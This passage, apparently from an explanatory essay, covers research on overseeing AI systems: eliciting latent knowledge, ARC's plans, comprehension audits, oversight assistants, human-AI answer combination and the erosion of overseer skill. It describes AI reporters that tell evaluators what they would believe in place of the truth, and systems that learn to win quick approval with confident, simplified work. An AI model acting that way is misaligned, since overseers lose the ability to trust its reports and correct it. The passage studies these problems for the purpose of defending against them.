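People can supply correct answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. If people make mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 situations and get 10 wrong. The direct translator will match 990 of the labels, while a perfect simulator will match all 1,000.

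Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to separate the two. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might fool them all. A person could also operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick a person could invent. The second kind of reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics people do not know.

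AI assistants could try to teach people the missing physics. But training an AI system to explain something may take far more computing power than training one only to predict it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which might need much less of it to train than one that explains why each protein has its shape. They argue that the difficulty remains even if methods like debate work as well as anyone could hope.

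The predictor's concepts may also differ from ours. For example, it might have no concept of a diamond and represent only what is at each point in space. We could then translate its concepts into ours fairly easily, by looking for the points that contain diamond. If its concepts were less familiar, people might not know which of them to look at.

### Where the problem stands now

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress within a year. ARC then held a competition that drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody has yet found a method that is sure to work.

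Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI system considers most probable, and they prove two results about training in which an evaluator rewards answers. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the system can learn, any system that does as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or one that simulates the evaluator.

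The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training cannot guarantee honesty if it depends on behaviour alone and does not favour some equally capable systems over others. Real training tends to favour some solutions, and it might favour honest ones. But nobody knows whether it does, and people could not find out from the system's answers in training. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether feedback based on a system's internal workings could help. They also assume that people and the system have matching concepts, which may not be true.

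Methods that look inside a model have not worked reliably so far. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several, along with methods that only use prompts, on small language models and questions whose answers the researchers knew. Some methods look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, without anyone labeling the statements first. With statements about politics, most methods instead separated them by political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. With a mix of mathematical solutions and political opinions, one method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

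No method did well on all three of the difficulties tested. The paper did not test every kind of method, but it points out a danger that applies to all of them. People most need these methods when they have no answers to check the results against, so they may not notice a failure until it does serious damage.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on the judgements of evaluators of different quality, telling it each time which quality of evaluator to imitate. People would then ask it to judge as an ideal evaluator would. But on questions too hard for people, nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's judgements to train on, so the model would have to work them out. It might instead learn to imitate a slightly better human evaluator.

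Christiano returned to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in August 2026, and *Returning to ARC* describes its current plan. ARC wants to explain step by step how a neural network produces its behaviour in training, then use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, it might show that a reporter answers correctly only because it works out what viewers would believe. Researchers could then predict that the reporter would be wrong whenever the camera fooled the viewers, even if they had never seen this happen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to detect structure in a model as training creates it, so that nobody has to make sense of the finished model all at once.

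The plan assumes that every regularity in what a computation does has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the model. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely true, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found explanations eventually, but he gives the second less than even odds. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a search for explanations must divide its computing power among everything it could explain, and that nobody knows how to do this. A later reply says that the current version of the plan does not seem to require solving that problem.

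Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before then at 20–30%. He therefore thinks they will probably last that long, but not necessarily that they will be enough to make AI safe.

### What people would still have to grasp

Other proposals try to make better use of people's existing abilities. They differ in how much a person would have to understand.

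Comprehension audits require the most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher who says, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student. The people questioned may not use AI to answer. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done, and must be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do this. If they fail, work on that project stops until they understand it.

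Auditors can find a general decline in understanding by examining only a few projects. If a team does not understand 20% of its projects, ten random audits have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is only 1%, the chance is about 10%. Audits also don't test judgement, since someone could explain every line of an honesty test and still be wrong about whether it measures honesty.

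The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposes training specialised AI systems, called *oversight assistants*, to help people oversee other AI systems. A person who uses one has less to understand. One such assistant searches for conversations in which a model gives harmful advice. Finding these among millions of possible conversations is hard, but recognising the harmful advice is usually easy, so developers can train the assistant automatically, with another model as the judge. Another assistant describes what makes a particular part of a neural network active, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts the activity. A small model trained for this task did better than GPT-4, a much larger general model, which suggests that an overseer need not be more capable overall than the system it oversees.

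Steinhardt wants to measure assistants by whether people who have used them can correctly answer questions about the system. This is a good test when somebody knows the answers. But people won't know how many problems an assistant missed, and training the assistant works less well for problems people wouldn't recognise.

Combining human and AI judgements asks the least of people, who only have to give an answer. It can help even if they are no better than the AI, as long as the two make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions from 416 people. Some questions were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe, others about whether a model was lying. Groups of three people, voting, were right 62.5% of the time, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong. If somebody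 could always tell which of the two to believe, the combination would be right

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

of the time. But nobody can always tell. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the answers, mostly based on how confident the people and the models were. Across 260 combinations of task, model and method, even the best rule for each did slightly worse on average than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. They had also chosen questions that AI models often got wrong and that had reliable answers, so there may be less to gain on other questions, and on fuzzy ones it would be harder to work out a rule.

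People were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes when they had its help. In one version, people saw up to three answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. On questions Sonnet got wrong when working alone, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time and groups with help only 20.6%. On questions Sonnet got right, people were more accurate with help. So the help seems to have moved people towards the model's answers whether or not they were right, although the comparison was not designed to prove cause and effect.

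### Losing the ability to oversee

The effect of AI help on people's judgement may also build up over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation, in which the operator of an increasingly automated system gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. The paper argues that AI agents have the same effect. People who have to approve one action after another stop reading what they approve, and programmers lose touch with the code they are supposed to review.

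The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study is weak evidence about whether those people would be worse at catching mistakes. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, provide stronger evidence. Programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar code library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults in code, and on average they did not work significantly faster. But these programmers were learning something new, and experts may keep skills they already have for longer.

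Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make AI systems worse. If developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, the systems may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that people approve quickly. People would then examine the work less, and their approvals would become worse training data. Nobody has shown this whole cycle, but it requires only the kind of training on approval that Wen and colleagues studied, with judges who get worse over time.

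One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only gives people documents to read, while an agent asks them to approve actions in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations from the AI system will solve the problem. They reply that people often don't read explanations closely, and may trust a system more because it gives one, even a wrong one.

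They recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, take breaks, and switch between tasks. Overseers could also write down their own judgement before seeing the AI system's. The results of Shi and colleagues support this, since people corrected more of the model's mistakes when they had not seen its suggestions.

Employers can test whether an overseer is still paying attention by secretly adding known errors to an AI system's work. An overseer who catches 18 of 20 in January and 9 of 20 in June probably needs a rest or more practice. But somebody has to invent the errors, so at least one person can recognise them. An overseer could catch all of them and still miss the mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most.
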